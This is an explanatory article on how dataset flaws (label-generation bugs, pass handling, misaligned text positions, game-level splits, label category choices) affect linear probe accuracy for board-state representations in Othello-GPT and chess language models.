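# Dataset quality and probe accuracy: telling flawed board-state data from a missing representation

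## What a board-state probe measures and where its labels come from

A board-state probe is a small classifier that reads the contents of a game board from a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. Researchers use such probes mainly on language models trained on written records of Othello, chess or checkers games. These models receive only the moves, not the board, so an accurate probe suggests that the network has learned to work out the board from the moves.

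The score also depends on the dataset. The researcher supplies the labels the probe learns from and chooses the test positions, and faults in either can lower or raise the accuracy. A low score may therefore come from a representation the network lacks or from a flawed dataset, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### Models that learn from moves alone

A sequence model predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. In the models behind chatbots, the items are fragments of words. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a model on chess moves instead, because a list of moves fixes the place of every piece, whereas it is hard to establish exactly what situation a passage of prose describes. They gave the model the start of a game and the square of one piece, then checked whether it predicted a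 square that the piece could legally reach. With enough training games, it did so with high accuracy. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used Othello, a simpler game, and examined the model's activations as well as its predictions.

In the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, play starts with two black and two white discs in the centre of an eight-by-eight board, and Black moves first. A player places a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken row, column or diagonal of one or more opposing discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. All opposing discs enclosed this way then flip to the player's colour. A player must pass if no move would flip a disc, and may not pass otherwise. Discs never leave their squares, and the game ends when neither side can move.

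Flipping makes the board hard to recover from a list of moves. In the federation's sample game, Black opens at C4, which turns the white disc on D4 black. White replies at C3, which turns it white again. The disc has changed colour twice, though D4 appears in neither move. Late in a game, a disc may have flipped many times, and its present colour depends on what was on the squares around it at each flip.

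Li and colleagues trained their network, Othello-GPT, on sequences of moves, without giving it the rules or the board. They wrote each game as a sentence in a vocabulary of 60 words, one for every square except the four in the centre, which are already occupied at the start. The vocabulary has no word for a pass, so counting the moves does not always show whose turn it is. The network has 8 layers and the same design as the early GPT language models, and it began with random weights. For each partial game, it produced a probability for each of the 60 squares, and training adjusted the weights to raise the probability of the next move in the record. One version of the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on a smaller set of championship games between human players.

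On new games, the first-choice move of the network trained on random play was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because when Li and colleagues retrained the network without any game that opened at C5, which removed a quarter of the tree of possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02%. (Their games start from the mirror image of the federation's position, which makes C5 a legal opening.) The error rate does not show how the network finds legal moves. It might compute the board internally, or rely on many shallow correlations between moves, which Li and colleagues call "surface statistics".

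### The probe and its formula

After each move, every layer of Othello-GPT computes 512 numbers, called activations, from the game so far. Training shapes them only through their effect on the next prediction, and nothing in the network indicates what any of them represents.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed studying what a layer's activations contain by fitting a simple classifier to them and seeing how well it predicts a chosen fact. They compared their probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once, because the network stays frozen and the measurement doesn't change it.

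For a single Othello square, the linear probe of Li and colleagues is

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W x)$$

Here *x* is the list of 512 activations at one layer after one move, and *W* is a table of weights with three rows of 512. Multiplying them gives three weighted sums of the activations, which are the scores for black, white and empty. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three. For example, scores of 2, 0 and −1 become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The probe's answer is the category with the highest probability.

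A board takes 64 such classifiers, which share the same input activations but have separate weights. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, stacked them into one array of 512 × 64 × 3, or 98,304 weights, and trained a separate array for each layer. Chess needs more categories, and Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used 13 for each square: one for empty and one for each of the six kinds of piece in each colour.

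Restricting a probe to weighted sums limits what it can compute itself. Whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, since a disc stays there once a move names the square, but the disc's colour is not, because it depends on the flips. A linear probe has little capacity to compute flips, so an accurate one indicates, as Karvonen argues for chess, that the network has already turned the moves into something close to a board. Li and colleagues also trained probes with an intermediate stage, softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. These probes can read boards that the network stores in a nonlinear form, but they can also compute more themselves, so a high score is harder to attribute to the network.

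Training the probe adjusts *W* so that its probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A label is what the dataset records as the contents of one square at one position. Researchers then test the probe on other positions, because a classifier with tens of thousands of weights can fit accidental patterns in its training examples. Karvonen trained on 10,000 games and tested on another 10,000, none of them from the chess model's own training data. Nanda and colleagues tested on 1,000 held-out games. Li and colleagues randomly split pairs of activations and square contents, using four-fifths for training and one-fifth for testing. This kind of split can put positions from the same game in both sets unless the researcher keeps games whole. Accuracy is the share of squares, across all test positions, for which the probe's prediction matches the label.

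### Where the labels come from

In Othello, a short program can produce the labels. It sets up the four starting discs, replays the recorded moves, flips the captured discs, works out the passes, and saves the contents of all 64 squares after each move. No human has to judge the positions, so the number of labelled positions is limited only by the number of games.

Few probing experiments have labels that are fully determined by the model's input. Probes on general language models look for facts such as where a named city is, whether a statement is true, or how old the user is. Their labels come from reference works, human judgement, or how the examples were constructed, and the input text may not determine the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined published probes for each of these facts alongside Othello-GPT. In Othello, the best possible accuracy is exactly 100%, because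 the moves determine the board. Garg could not estimate the best possible accuracy for the other probes, because predicting a city's location from its name, for example, requires knowledge that the probe's training data do not contain.

Even when a program can compute the board, the researcher must choose the categories for the labels. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists the need to define a property before looking for it as an inherent limit of probing. The program may also contain a mistake, or a correct board may be paired with the activations from the wrong move. In a game, the researcher can find such faults by checking the labels, because every square has a true answer.

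### Hiding a representation and faking one

Probe scores on board games matter beyond the study of games because they bear on whether a model that only predicts sequences can build an internal model of whatever produced them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls Othello-GPT a "compelling affirmative example" of this. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses it as an example of a system that learns the rules and the board without access to either. The claim is now well known enough to have a name, which appears in the title of *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). It also has critics. The survey of earlier work in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites the Othello and chess probes alongside an analysis that found Othello-GPT's internal model fragmented and studies in which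 generative models failed tests of their output.

Flawed data can mislead either side of this dispute, and one way is by hiding a representation that the network has. Wrong labels lower the measured accuracy of a probe that reads the board correctly. Even with perfect labels, a linear probe may fail if the categories do not match how the network stores the board. Li and colleagues got poor results from linear probes for black and white, but Nanda and colleagues got nearly perfect results from the same network after relabelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

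Flawed data can also let a probe score well on a network that doesn't represent the board. This happens when the labels are easy to predict from something simpler, such as how far the game has gone or which squares have appeared in the moves. Almost any network that processes the moves will preserve this simpler information, and the probe can use it to predict the labels.

Suppose two researchers each report a probe accuracy of about 90%. The first has a network that represents every square correctly and a probe that reads every square correctly, but a fault in the data has replaced one label in ten, at random, with a wrong one. The probe matches the labels on only 90% of squares because the other 10% are mislabeled. The second researcher has correct labels but tests only on positions after the second move of the game, when there are six discs on the board and 58 of the 64 squares are empty.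 A probe that ignores the activations and always answers "empty" scores 58/64, or 90.6%, even if the network does not represent the board at all.

Checking only the occupied squares would separate these two cases, since the first probe would still match about nine labels in ten there and the second would match none. The overall figure fits both cases, as well as a third in which the data are sound and the network gets a tenth of the squares wrong. Always guessing "empty" is much less accurate over whole games, because the board fills up. Li and colleagues report an error rate of 52.95% for this guess, so it is right about 47% of the time.

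Researchers therefore need a lower and an upper reference point for a score. The floor is the accuracy possible from simple facts about the input, without the computation that the researcher hopes to detect. For the second researcher, it is at least 90.6%. The ceiling is the best accuracy possible on the data with perfect use of the whole input. The first researcher's random label errors have lowered it from 100% to 90%. Garg calls the distance between the floor and the ceiling the headroom, and a score is informative only within it. The first researcher's probe is already at its ceiling, while the second researcher's has not risen above its floor, although correct labels leave up to 9.4 percentage points of headroom.

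The untrained-network baseline is the accuracy of the same kind of probe on a network of the same design with random weights. It is often high, because a random network transforms its input but preserves much of the information in it. Alain and Bengio saw this in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, where passing the images through untrained layers cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%. In Karvonen's chess experiment, the best probe on the larger trained model classified 99.6% of squares correctly, while the best probe on the same architecture with random weights reached 74.7%. Training therefore accounts for about 25 percentage points of the chess score.

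## Making the labels: replaying games and matching each board to the right point in the text

The labels behind Karvonen's chess scores came from a program that replayed recorded games. To produce such labels, a researcher parses each written game into moves, replays them in a rules engine (a program that applies the game's rules), records the board after every move, pairs each board with the activations at the right point in the text, and divides the games between training and testing. Mistakes can enter at any step, but most leave a recognisable pattern when the researcher counts errors separately by square, kind of piece and move number.

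Karvonen's released code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, carries out all five steps for chess. It also includes an Othello engine copied from the Othello-GPT code.

### Parsing and replaying a chess game

Chess notation gives a piece and its destination, but usually omits the square it came from. In "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", White moves a pawn to e4, Black moves a pawn to e5, and White moves a knight to f3. A program needs the current board to work out which knight can reach f3. Sometimes two knights could reach it but one is pinned, so moving it would expose its own king to capture. The notation is still "Nf3", because only the other knight may legally move. A home-made replay program that ignores pins can move the wrong knight, and the labels on both knights' starting squares then stay wrong until later moves overwrite them.

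Special moves cause similar errors. Castling moves both the king and a rook, so a program that moves only the king leaves the rook in its corner. After White castles on the king's side, the labels wrongly show a rook on h1 and an empty square on f1. In an en passant capture, a pawn takes an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares, by moving to the square behind it. The notation doesn't include the captured pawn's square, so a program that doesn't handle this rule leaves that pawn on the fourth or fifth rank. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece, usually a queen. A program that misses this promotion produces a pawn label on a rank where no pawn can stand.

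These faults persist after the move that causes them, so the number of errors rises with the move number. They affect only a few squares and one or two kinds of piece, which helps distinguish them from errors that arise when the network's representation of the whole board gradually degrades.

*chess_llm_interpretability* passes each move to an established chess library that handles all of these rules, but its parser is more fragile. When it can't read a move, it stops replaying without a warning and labels every later character with the last board it reached. This is deliberate, because the code cuts every game to 365 characters and the last move is often incomplete. It does no harm at the end of the text, where the characters of an unfinished move should have the preceding board as their label anyway. But if the parser stops in the middle of a game, the labels stay the same while the moves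 continue, and at first each further half-move (one turn by one player) makes about two more squares wrong. Accuracy then falls with move number, just as it would if the network represented the board less accurately later in long games. The researcher can distinguish the two causes by looking at individual games, because the parsing failure affects only some of them and its errors begin abruptly at one move.

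Small differences in notation can trigger this fault. The parser is written for "1.e4", but many chess files contain "1. e4", with a space after the number. Given such a file, the parser would try to read an empty move after "1.", stop, and label the whole game with the starting position. A probe could then score 100% by memorising that position. Castling can cause the same fault, because some files write it with zeros and others with the capital letter O. A parser that accepts only one form would freeze each game's labels at the first castling move written in the other form.

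Cutting the games also determines which positions the dataset contains. The code discards the roughly half of games that are shorter than 365 characters, then drops the quarter of the remaining games with the fewest moves. It also reads the same number of positions from every game, limited by the game with the fewest reading points. Long endgames and most promotions therefore hardly appear, so a high score on this dataset is weak evidence about how well the network follows them.

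### Illegal moves and swapped squares in Othello

The Othello engine in *chess_llm_interpretability* infers passes because the move lists omit them. If a move would flip no discs for the player whose turn it is, the engine treats the turn as a pass and tries the move for the opponent. It stops with an error only if the move is illegal for both players. It does not check whether the first player had another legal move, which would have made passing illegal. A corrupted game can therefore continue with discs of the wrong colour on the board.

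This could easily happen with the same file, which has two functions that convert a square's name into a number, one counting columns from 1 and the other from 0. The first turns "C4" into 19 and the second into 20. At the start of a game, square 19 is a legal move for Black. Square 20 is illegal for Black but legal for White, so the engine would assume Black had passed and accept it as White's move without an error.

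Rows and columns are also easy to swap. This engine uses letters for rows and digits for columns, the reverse of ordinary Othello notation. Swapping them reflects the board across one diagonal, and because the reflection leaves Othello's starting position and rules unchanged, every game remains legal. The probe's accuracy does not change if the whole dataset uses one convention, but if the training and test labels use different ones, 56 of the 64 squares get another square's label. The eight squares on the diagonal stay correct, so near-perfect accuracy there and much lower accuracy elsewhere indicate a swap. In chess, printing one labelled board reveals a swap, because White's pawns start in a column instead of a row.

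### Pairing each board with a point in the text

In Othello-GPT, each move is a single token, the unit of text that a language model processes at one step. The board after each move should therefore be matched to the activations at that move's token. The network takes at most 59 moves as input, so the board after the sixtieth has no matching activations. Garg leaves out these final positions, which made up 1.6% of the sample.

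Karvonen's chess model reads one character at a time, so it produces several sets of activations during a single move. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, point out that there is no clear true board partway through a move. For example, at the "f" in "Nf3", the text shows that a knight is going to the f-file, but not which square it will reach. Under the rules of chess the old board still stands, but a network that predicts moves well may already have begun to represent the likely new one. Castling stays ambiguous for longer, because "0-0" is both a complete kingside castling move and the start of "0-0-0", queenside castling, until the next character shows which was played.

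Following Karvonen's earlier chess work, Karvonen and colleagues read the board only at the full stop after each move number, when Black's last move is complete and White's next move has not begun. They also report that linear probes find little board information at some other characters.

*chess_llm_interpretability* gives every character a label but changes the board only at a space. For the text "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", this produces the following labels:

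| Last character read | Moves the text has fixed | Board used as the label |
|---|---|---|
| "." in "1." | none | starting position |
| "4" in "e4" | e4 | starting position |
| space after "e4" | e4 | after e4 |
| "5" in "e5" | e4, e5 | after e4 |
| "." in "2." | e4, e5 | after e5 |
| "f" in "Nf3" | e4, e5 | after e5 |

The labels are correct at the full stops, where the released probes use them. At the last character of a move, they are one half-move behind, so a researcher who reused this code but read activations there would have an off-by-one error throughout the dataset.

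Suppose a probe reads the current board perfectly, but the labels are one half-move old. An ordinary chess move, capture or not, changes two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it reaches. The probe therefore matches the labels on 62 of 64 squares, or 96.9%. The figure drops to 95.3% after an en passant capture, which changes three squares, and to 93.8% after castling, which changes four. These scores look like those of a good but imperfect network. The fault becomes obvious when the researcher separately scores the squares changed by the latest move, because the probe disagrees with the labels on every one of those squares and nowhere else.

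Labels can also be a full move (two half-moves) ahead of the activations. For an experiment on predicting the next move, the code deliberately pairs each set of activations with the board at the next reading point. If a researcher left this shift on while probing the current board, up to four squares would usually differ, and a probe that read the current board perfectly would score about 93.8%.

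Karvonen's best probe, at 99.6% accuracy, gets about one square wrong in every four boards. If the labels lagged the text by half a move, a probe that read the current board perfectly would get two squares wrong on every board, so such a lag is unlikely. The probe could score this high despite a lag only if the activations also retained the previous board clearly enough for it to read that instead.

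### Whose turn it is, and the problem of passes

Many probes follow Nanda and colleagues in labelling pieces "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, so the labels depend on whose turn it is as well as on the board. Because chess players cannot pass, turns always alternate, and the reading point determines whose turn it is. At every full stop White is about to move, so White's pieces are "mine" and Black's are "yours". To probe Black's turns, *chess_llm_interpretability* reads the space after White's move.

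In Othello they do not. A simple program might assume that Black makes the odd-numbered moves and White the even-numbered ones. This rule, known as move parity, holds until someone passes. The same player then moves twice in a row, and from that point the program has the wrong player to move. Every disc labelled "mine" should be "yours", and the reverse, until a second pass restores the pattern. The labels are therefore reversed on every occupied square after an odd number of passes, while empty squares remain correct. This gives

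$$\text{label error rate} = \text{share of positions affected} \times \text{share of squares occupied}$$

where the second factor is the average over the affected positions. Take a game of 60 moves in which Black has to pass after move 50. The network can read the positions after moves 1 to 59, and the labels are reversed in the ten positions after moves 50 to 59. These are 16.9% of the 59 positions. The board holds 54 discs at the start of this stretch and 63 at the end, so on average 91.4% of its squares are occupied. Multiplying the two shares gives a label error rate of 15.5% for this game. If one game in five had such a pass and the others had none, the rate for the whole dataset would be 3.1%. All the errors would fall on occupied squares late in the game, where a reader might expect a network to struggle.

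The error counts against the probe only if the network accounts for the pass. Garg tested this with Othello-GPT on 1,000 games of random legal play. The network's top-ranked move was legal in 99.94% of all positions and in 98.67% of positions after a pass. The player who just passed had no legal move, so a network that missed the pass and predicted a move for that player could be right only by accident. The high rate suggests that the network nearly always identifies who moves next, so parity labels would count its correct representation as wrong.

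Using the rules engine's record of whose turn it is reduces the problem, but may not remove it. The engine in *chess_llm_interpretability* detects a pass only when it replays the following move, so if Black is forced to pass, it still lists Black as the player to move until then. In the example above, labels based on this record would be wrong only in the position after move 50, which lowers the game's label error rate from 15.5% to 1.4%. Garg's figures imply that no more than about 4.3% of positions in random play can follow a pass, because the network made only 34 illegal predictions in 58,992 positions and its error rate after passes was 1.33%. Checking after each move whether the next player has a legal move, and switching players if not, fixes the remaining errors.

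It is only partly clear how published Othello probes handle passes. Karvonen and colleagues use mine/yours labels for Othello without stating how they determine the player to move after a pass. They take activations only from positions before White's move. If those positions were found by taking every second move, a pass would reintroduce the parity fault. The plotting functions in *chess_llm_interpretability* use parity only to caption each move as Black's or White's, which doesn't affect the probe's labels. Garg's program must identify passes, because it scores the positions after them separately.

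Garg's linear probe matched 98.6% of mine/yours labels, so if it correctly identified the owners, at most 1.4% of the labels could be wrong. Under parity labelling, a pass after move 50 in roughly one game in eleven would make that many labels wrong. The fault may therefore have gone unnoticed in some published data, though it cannot be large in Garg's.

### Splitting the data by game

Neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical. In chess, at least 60 of the 64 squares stay the same after each half-move. If a researcher shuffles all positions before splitting them into training and test sets, many test boards will have neighbours in the training set. The probe can then score well partly by memorising particular games. This effect tends to be largest when the probe has many weights and few training games, and it can also raise the score of a random network.

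The solution is to assign whole games to one side or the other, as *chess_llm_interpretability* does. Karvonen and colleagues used 1,000 games to interpret the features they extracted from the network and another 1,000 to score them. Garg took eight random positions from each of 1,000 games and used 60% of the games to fit the probe, 20% to choose the layer and type of classifier, and 20% for the final test. The choice needs its own games because picking the best of many probes on the test games would make the winner look better than it is.

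The same reasoning applies to margins of error. Garg's sample has 512,000 labelled squares from only 1,000 games, and squares from one game tend to be right or wrong together, so Garg estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole test games. Treating each square as independent would make the result look far more precise than it is.

### Why consistent mistakes can disappear

A labeling mistake does not change the probe's overall accuracy if it amounts to a fixed, one-to-one renaming of categories or squares. If the labels swap black and white throughout the dataset, training gives the category "white" the weights that would otherwise have gone to "black", and the accuracy is the same as with correct names. Similarly, if every label for C4 really describes D3, the weights for C4 learn to read D3, and the score averaged over the board does not change.

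An inconsistent mistake has no such remedy. If the dataset swaps black and white in a tenth of the games, nearly identical activations get different labels, and the probe can't reliably distinguish the affected games. It is most accurate when it predicts the majority labels, which makes it wrong on the occupied squares in the other tenth. About 53% of squares are occupied on average over an Othello game, so accuracy falls by about 5.3 percentage points. Reversals after a pass are also inconsistent, since they affect only some positions.

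A probe can learn to correct for only part of some consistent labeling mistakes. For example, Othello labels might use mine/yours names and always be one half-move old. If a move flips three discs and leaves 34 on the board, the old labels have the opposite name for 30 of them, because the turn has changed, and show the new disc's square as empty. The old labels are still right for the three flipped discs, which belong to the opponent of the player about to move both before and after the flip. A probe trained on correct labels would therefore match the old ones on only 33 of the 64 squares, or 51.6%. A probe trained on the old labels can learn to swap the two names, which makes the 30 discs right but the three flipped discs wrong. The new disc's square also remains wrong, so this probe matches the correct labels on 60 squares, or 93.8%.

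A labelling mistake that doesn't lower the probe's accuracy can still cause errors later. *chess_llm_interpretability* also uses its probes to delete a chosen piece from the network's internal board and observe how the network's moves change. If the probe's squares or colours are mislabelled, this experiment edits the wrong piece.

### Tests to run before training a probe

- Replay a short game with known results, such as the federation's sample Othello game, and print the boards. For chess, include castling on both sides, an en passant capture and a promotion.
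- Compare the number of moves in each text with the number the engine replayed. Only a final move cut short should be missing.
- Before accepting each Othello move, confirm that it is legal for the player to move, and accept a pass only when that player has no legal move.
- Count the squares that change between consecutive boards. A chess half-move must change two, three or four. An Othello move must fill one empty square and flip at least one disc.
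- For a sample of labels, take the text up to the character or move where the activations come from, replay only that text, and compare the result with the stored board. Choose some positions directly after a pass, and check the player to move as well.
- Confirm that no game, and no duplicate of a game, appears in both the training and test sets.

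## Choosing the categories the labels use

A probe can find only the categories that the researcher has chosen, so it can miss a representation even when every label is correct. In Othello-GPT, for example, two sets of correct labels for the same boards gave linear-probe scores about 24 percentage points apart.

### Two sets of labels for the same boards

Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty. With these labels, the error rate of linear probes never fell below 20.4% on the network trained on random games. The lowest error rate on a network with random weights was 26.7%, so training seemed to have lowered it by only about six points. The error rate of nonlinear probes fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer of the trained network, but stayed above 25% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the trained network represented the board, it did not do so in a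 simple linear form.

Nanda and colleagues kept the network and the linear probe but switched to mine/yours labels, which depend on who is about to move. Accuracy rose to 99.6%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own network of the same design and tried both sets of labels on every layer.

The table gives each probe's accuracy in per cent. The 2022 columns are converted from the error rates in Li and colleagues' paper, and the 2023 columns are from Hazineh and colleagues.

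| Layer | Colour labels, linear, untrained network (2022) | Colour labels, linear (2022) | Colour labels, nonlinear (2022) | Colour labels, linear (2023) | Mine/yours labels, linear (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.3 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 72.9 | 79.5 | 92.5 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 72.0 | 79.4 | 96.6 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 71.7 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
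| 6 | 71.5 | 78.4 | 98.2 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 71.3 | 77.8 | 98.3 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 71.1 | 76.9 | 95.4 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

With colour labels, the linear probe's accuracy is almost the same at every layer, which would suggest that the network computes nothing more about the board after the first layer. With mine/yours labels, accuracy rises through the first six layers. The choice of labels therefore affects conclusions about both whether and where the network computes the board state.

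Nanda and colleagues also report scores by layer, but their mine/yours row appears to be off by one layer. It gives 90.9% for the activations before the first layer, where they report that their probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time. A probe can't classify a square's contents correctly more often than that. Moving the row by one layer brings every score within 0.1 points of the last column above.

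More recent work starts from the relative labels. For example, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) calls the categories "current", "opponent" and "empty". That paper and Nanda and colleagues both describe the labels as alternating between odd and even moves, the parity rule that fails after a pass. If the network follows passes correctly, Nanda and colleagues' score of 99.6% means that few of their labels could be wrong for this reason.

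### Why a weighted sum cannot recover the colour

The colour of a disc depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and on which player that is. A disc is white when exactly one of the statements "this disc is mine" and "Black is to move" is true, and black otherwise. This relation is called exclusive-or, and no weighted sum of the two statements' truth values can reproduce it.

To see why, let *m* be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A linear probe can compute

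$$s = a\,m + b\,t + c$$

with any fixed numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and answer "black" when *s* is positive and "white" when it is negative. An occupied square has four possible cases:

| Player to move | Owner | Colour | Value of *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black | *a* + *b* + *c* |
| Black | yours | white | −*a* + *b* + *c* |
| White | mine | white | *a* − *b* + *c* |
| White | yours | black | −*a* − *b* + *c* |

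For the probe to be right every time, *s* must be positive in both black rows. Those two values of *s* add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be positive. But *s* must also be negative in both white rows, which also add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be negative. No choice of numbers meets both conditions. The same holds for the three-category probe, because it picks "black" over "white" when the difference between their scores is positive, and that difference is also a weighted sum.

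This also roughly predicts how badly the colour probe should do. A weighted sum could get three of the four rows right, but the probe is trained to assign accurate probabilities, and when the rows are equally common, the best it can do is give both colours even odds. It can still recognise empty squares, which Nanda and colleagues did with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer. About 47% of squares are empty over a whole game, so a probe that got all of these and half of the rest right would score about 73.5%. Hazineh and colleagues' colour probes scored between 74.9% and 75.8%. Li and colleagues' probes did a few points better than this estimate, but were still far too inaccurate to read the board from.

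A nonlinear probe can solve the problem with four intermediate numbers, one for each row of the table. ReLU(*m* + *t*) is 2 when the disc is "mine" and Black is to move, and 0 in the other three rows. ReLU(−*m* − *t*) is 2 only in the other row where the disc is black, so adding the two gives a score for "black". The nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues may have computed colours this way from a board that the network stored as "mine" and "yours".

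A linear probe can also succeed with colour labels if all its data comes from one player's turns, because "white" then always means "mine" or always means "yours". For this reason, Karvonen trained one group of chess probes on White's turns and another on Black's. The best group's 99.6% accuracy cannot show whether the chess network stores colour or ownership, because the score would be the same either way. Training a probe on White's turns and testing it on Black's could settle the question. The weights that detect white pawns on White's turns should detect black pawns on Black's turns if the network stores ownership, and white pawns if it stores colour.

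Nanda and colleagues draw a wider lesson about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a network that models gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation. Whether a probe finds a linear representation therefore depends partly on which quantity the researcher labels.

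### Labels that cover too narrow a range

Even when labels record the right quantity, a probe can fail to show whether a model represents it if most examples have nearly the same value. Karvonen's chess model was trained on games between people of different strengths, and estimating the players' strength should help it predict their moves. To test whether the model does this, Karvonen trained a linear probe to predict White's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength based on past results. The probe used activations between turns 25 and 35, because early moves reveal little about skill.

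The probe's predictions were off by 150 rating points on average. The same kind of probe on an untrained network was off by 215 points, so training had removed less than a third of the error. Most of the games had ratings between 1550 and 1900, a range so narrow that a probe that always predicted a typical rating would usually be close. Even a perfect reader of the moves couldn't do much better, because a 1700-rated player and a 1900-rated player often make the same moves. A good representation of skill could therefore improve the score only slightly.

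Karvonen then replaced the ratings with two categories, players below 1550 and players above 2050, and left out everyone in between. On the larger, 16-layer network, the best probe classified 90.5% of players correctly, compared with 69.3% on the untrained network. On the smaller, 8-layer network, it classified 88.6% correctly, compared with 70.2%. For the larger network, training reduced classification errors by more than two-thirds. The error measures for the two kinds of label are not strictly comparable, but the contrast with the untrained network is much clearer with the categories than with the ratings.

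The network may contain no more information about skill than the first probe found. A probe that estimates ratings and splits the players at 1800 misclassifies a player only when its estimate is off by more than 250 points. With an average error of 150 points, it can sort most of these players correctly even though its rating estimates are imprecise.

The drawback of the wider gap is that it makes the probe's task easier. A score of 90.5% does not show that the network can tell a 1700-rated player from a 1900-rated one, and it applies only to players outside the range where most of the games lie. A researcher who reports it should also give the two cut-offs and, ideally, the result for the full range.

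### The objection that researchers search for a good score

In both cases, the first set of labels gave a disappointing score and the second gave a good one. A sceptic can object that a researcher who keeps changing the labels will always find some scheme that gives a high score.

Luck is the easier part of the objection to answer. With 1,000 held-out games, the standard error of Nanda and colleagues' accuracy would be at most about 1.6 points even if all the squares in a game were right or wrong together. The mine/yours labels raised accuracy by more than 24 points, far too much for chance to explain even if the researchers had tried hundreds of schemes. The close match with Hazineh and colleagues' separately trained network is also evidence against luck.

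A search over label categories can lead to labels that are easy to predict without the board state, such as who placed each disc. A probe could read this from the moves with high accuracy even if the network never computes which discs flip.

The mine/yours labels do not have this weakness. Converting them to colours requires only knowing whose turn it is, which is the same for all 64 squares. Predicting the labels still requires working out which discs have flipped, which is the difficult part. Garg also found that someone who knows who placed each disc but ignores flips scores 80% with colours and 81% with mine/yours, so the new labels are not simply easier.

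Another reason to choose mine/yours labels does not depend on probe scores. Othello's rules are the same for both players, so a network that stores discs relative to the player about to move can use one procedure to find legal moves for either player. Hazineh and colleagues saw signs of this in the network's attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier moves. In the third and fourth layers, nearly every head attended either to the current player's moves or to the opponent's.

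### Changing the activations along the probe's directions

Another reply is to change the activations along the probe's directions and see whether the network's moves change accordingly. Nanda and colleagues did this in 1,000 test cases. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 with the original activations to 0.10 with the changed ones.

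This is strong evidence that the network uses what the probe found, but it does not settle which labels are right. Li and colleagues' nonlinear colour probes led to almost equally good edits, with an average of 0.12 errors in the comparison by Nanda and colleagues. On any turn, changing a disc's colour also changes its owner, so the intended board is the same with either method. Editing is simpler with the relative labels because it only requires adding a fixed vector, whereas the colour probes needed several rounds of adjustment to find a suitable change.

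Karvonen's rating categories passed a similar test. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a high-skill direction to the larger network's activations raised its win rate against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, adding the direction raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the win rate to 11.9%.

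An accurate probe does not always find a board representation that the network uses to choose moves. Hazineh and colleagues could change their eight-layer network's predictions by intervening on its middle layers, but not on its last two, where the probe was most accurate. They also found that single-layer networks encoded the board linearly without using it to choose moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* similarly reports that, in each of 24 chess networks, the changes to the final layer's activations that most affected the board probe were almost perpendicular to those that most affected the predicted move. Those probes read only the final layer, so the networks may still use a board representation in earlier layers.

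### Removing the directions and training again

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested whether Othello-GPT also represents the board outside the directions that a probe uses. They trained a mine/yours probe on activations from the end of layer 5 in 50,000 games, and it reached 99.4% accuracy on 10,000 test games. For each square, the probe's answer depends only on the differences between its three scores, and two directions in the activations determine those differences. They set the activations' components along these two directions to zero and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, which they describe as no better than random, and they conclude that the board representation is unique.

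The 33% figure is well below the roughly 47% that a constant answer of "empty" should score over whole games. This may be because Singh and colleagues averaged the accuracy over the three categories. A constant answer would then score exactly one-third, because it is right for one category and wrong for the other two. Alternatively, the second probe may not have trained properly, which would make its low score weaker evidence that the information had gone.

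If the score does mean chance performance, a linear probe can no longer tell whether the square is occupied or who owns the disc on it. The original directions would then have contained all the linearly readable information about the square at that layer. A nonlinear probe might still recover something, and other layers may represent the board differently.

The result also does not show that the network stores the board only once. Suppose two activations both hold +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A probe will learn to use their sum. Removing that direction leaves only their difference, which is zero for every disc, so a retrained probe fails even though the network held two copies.

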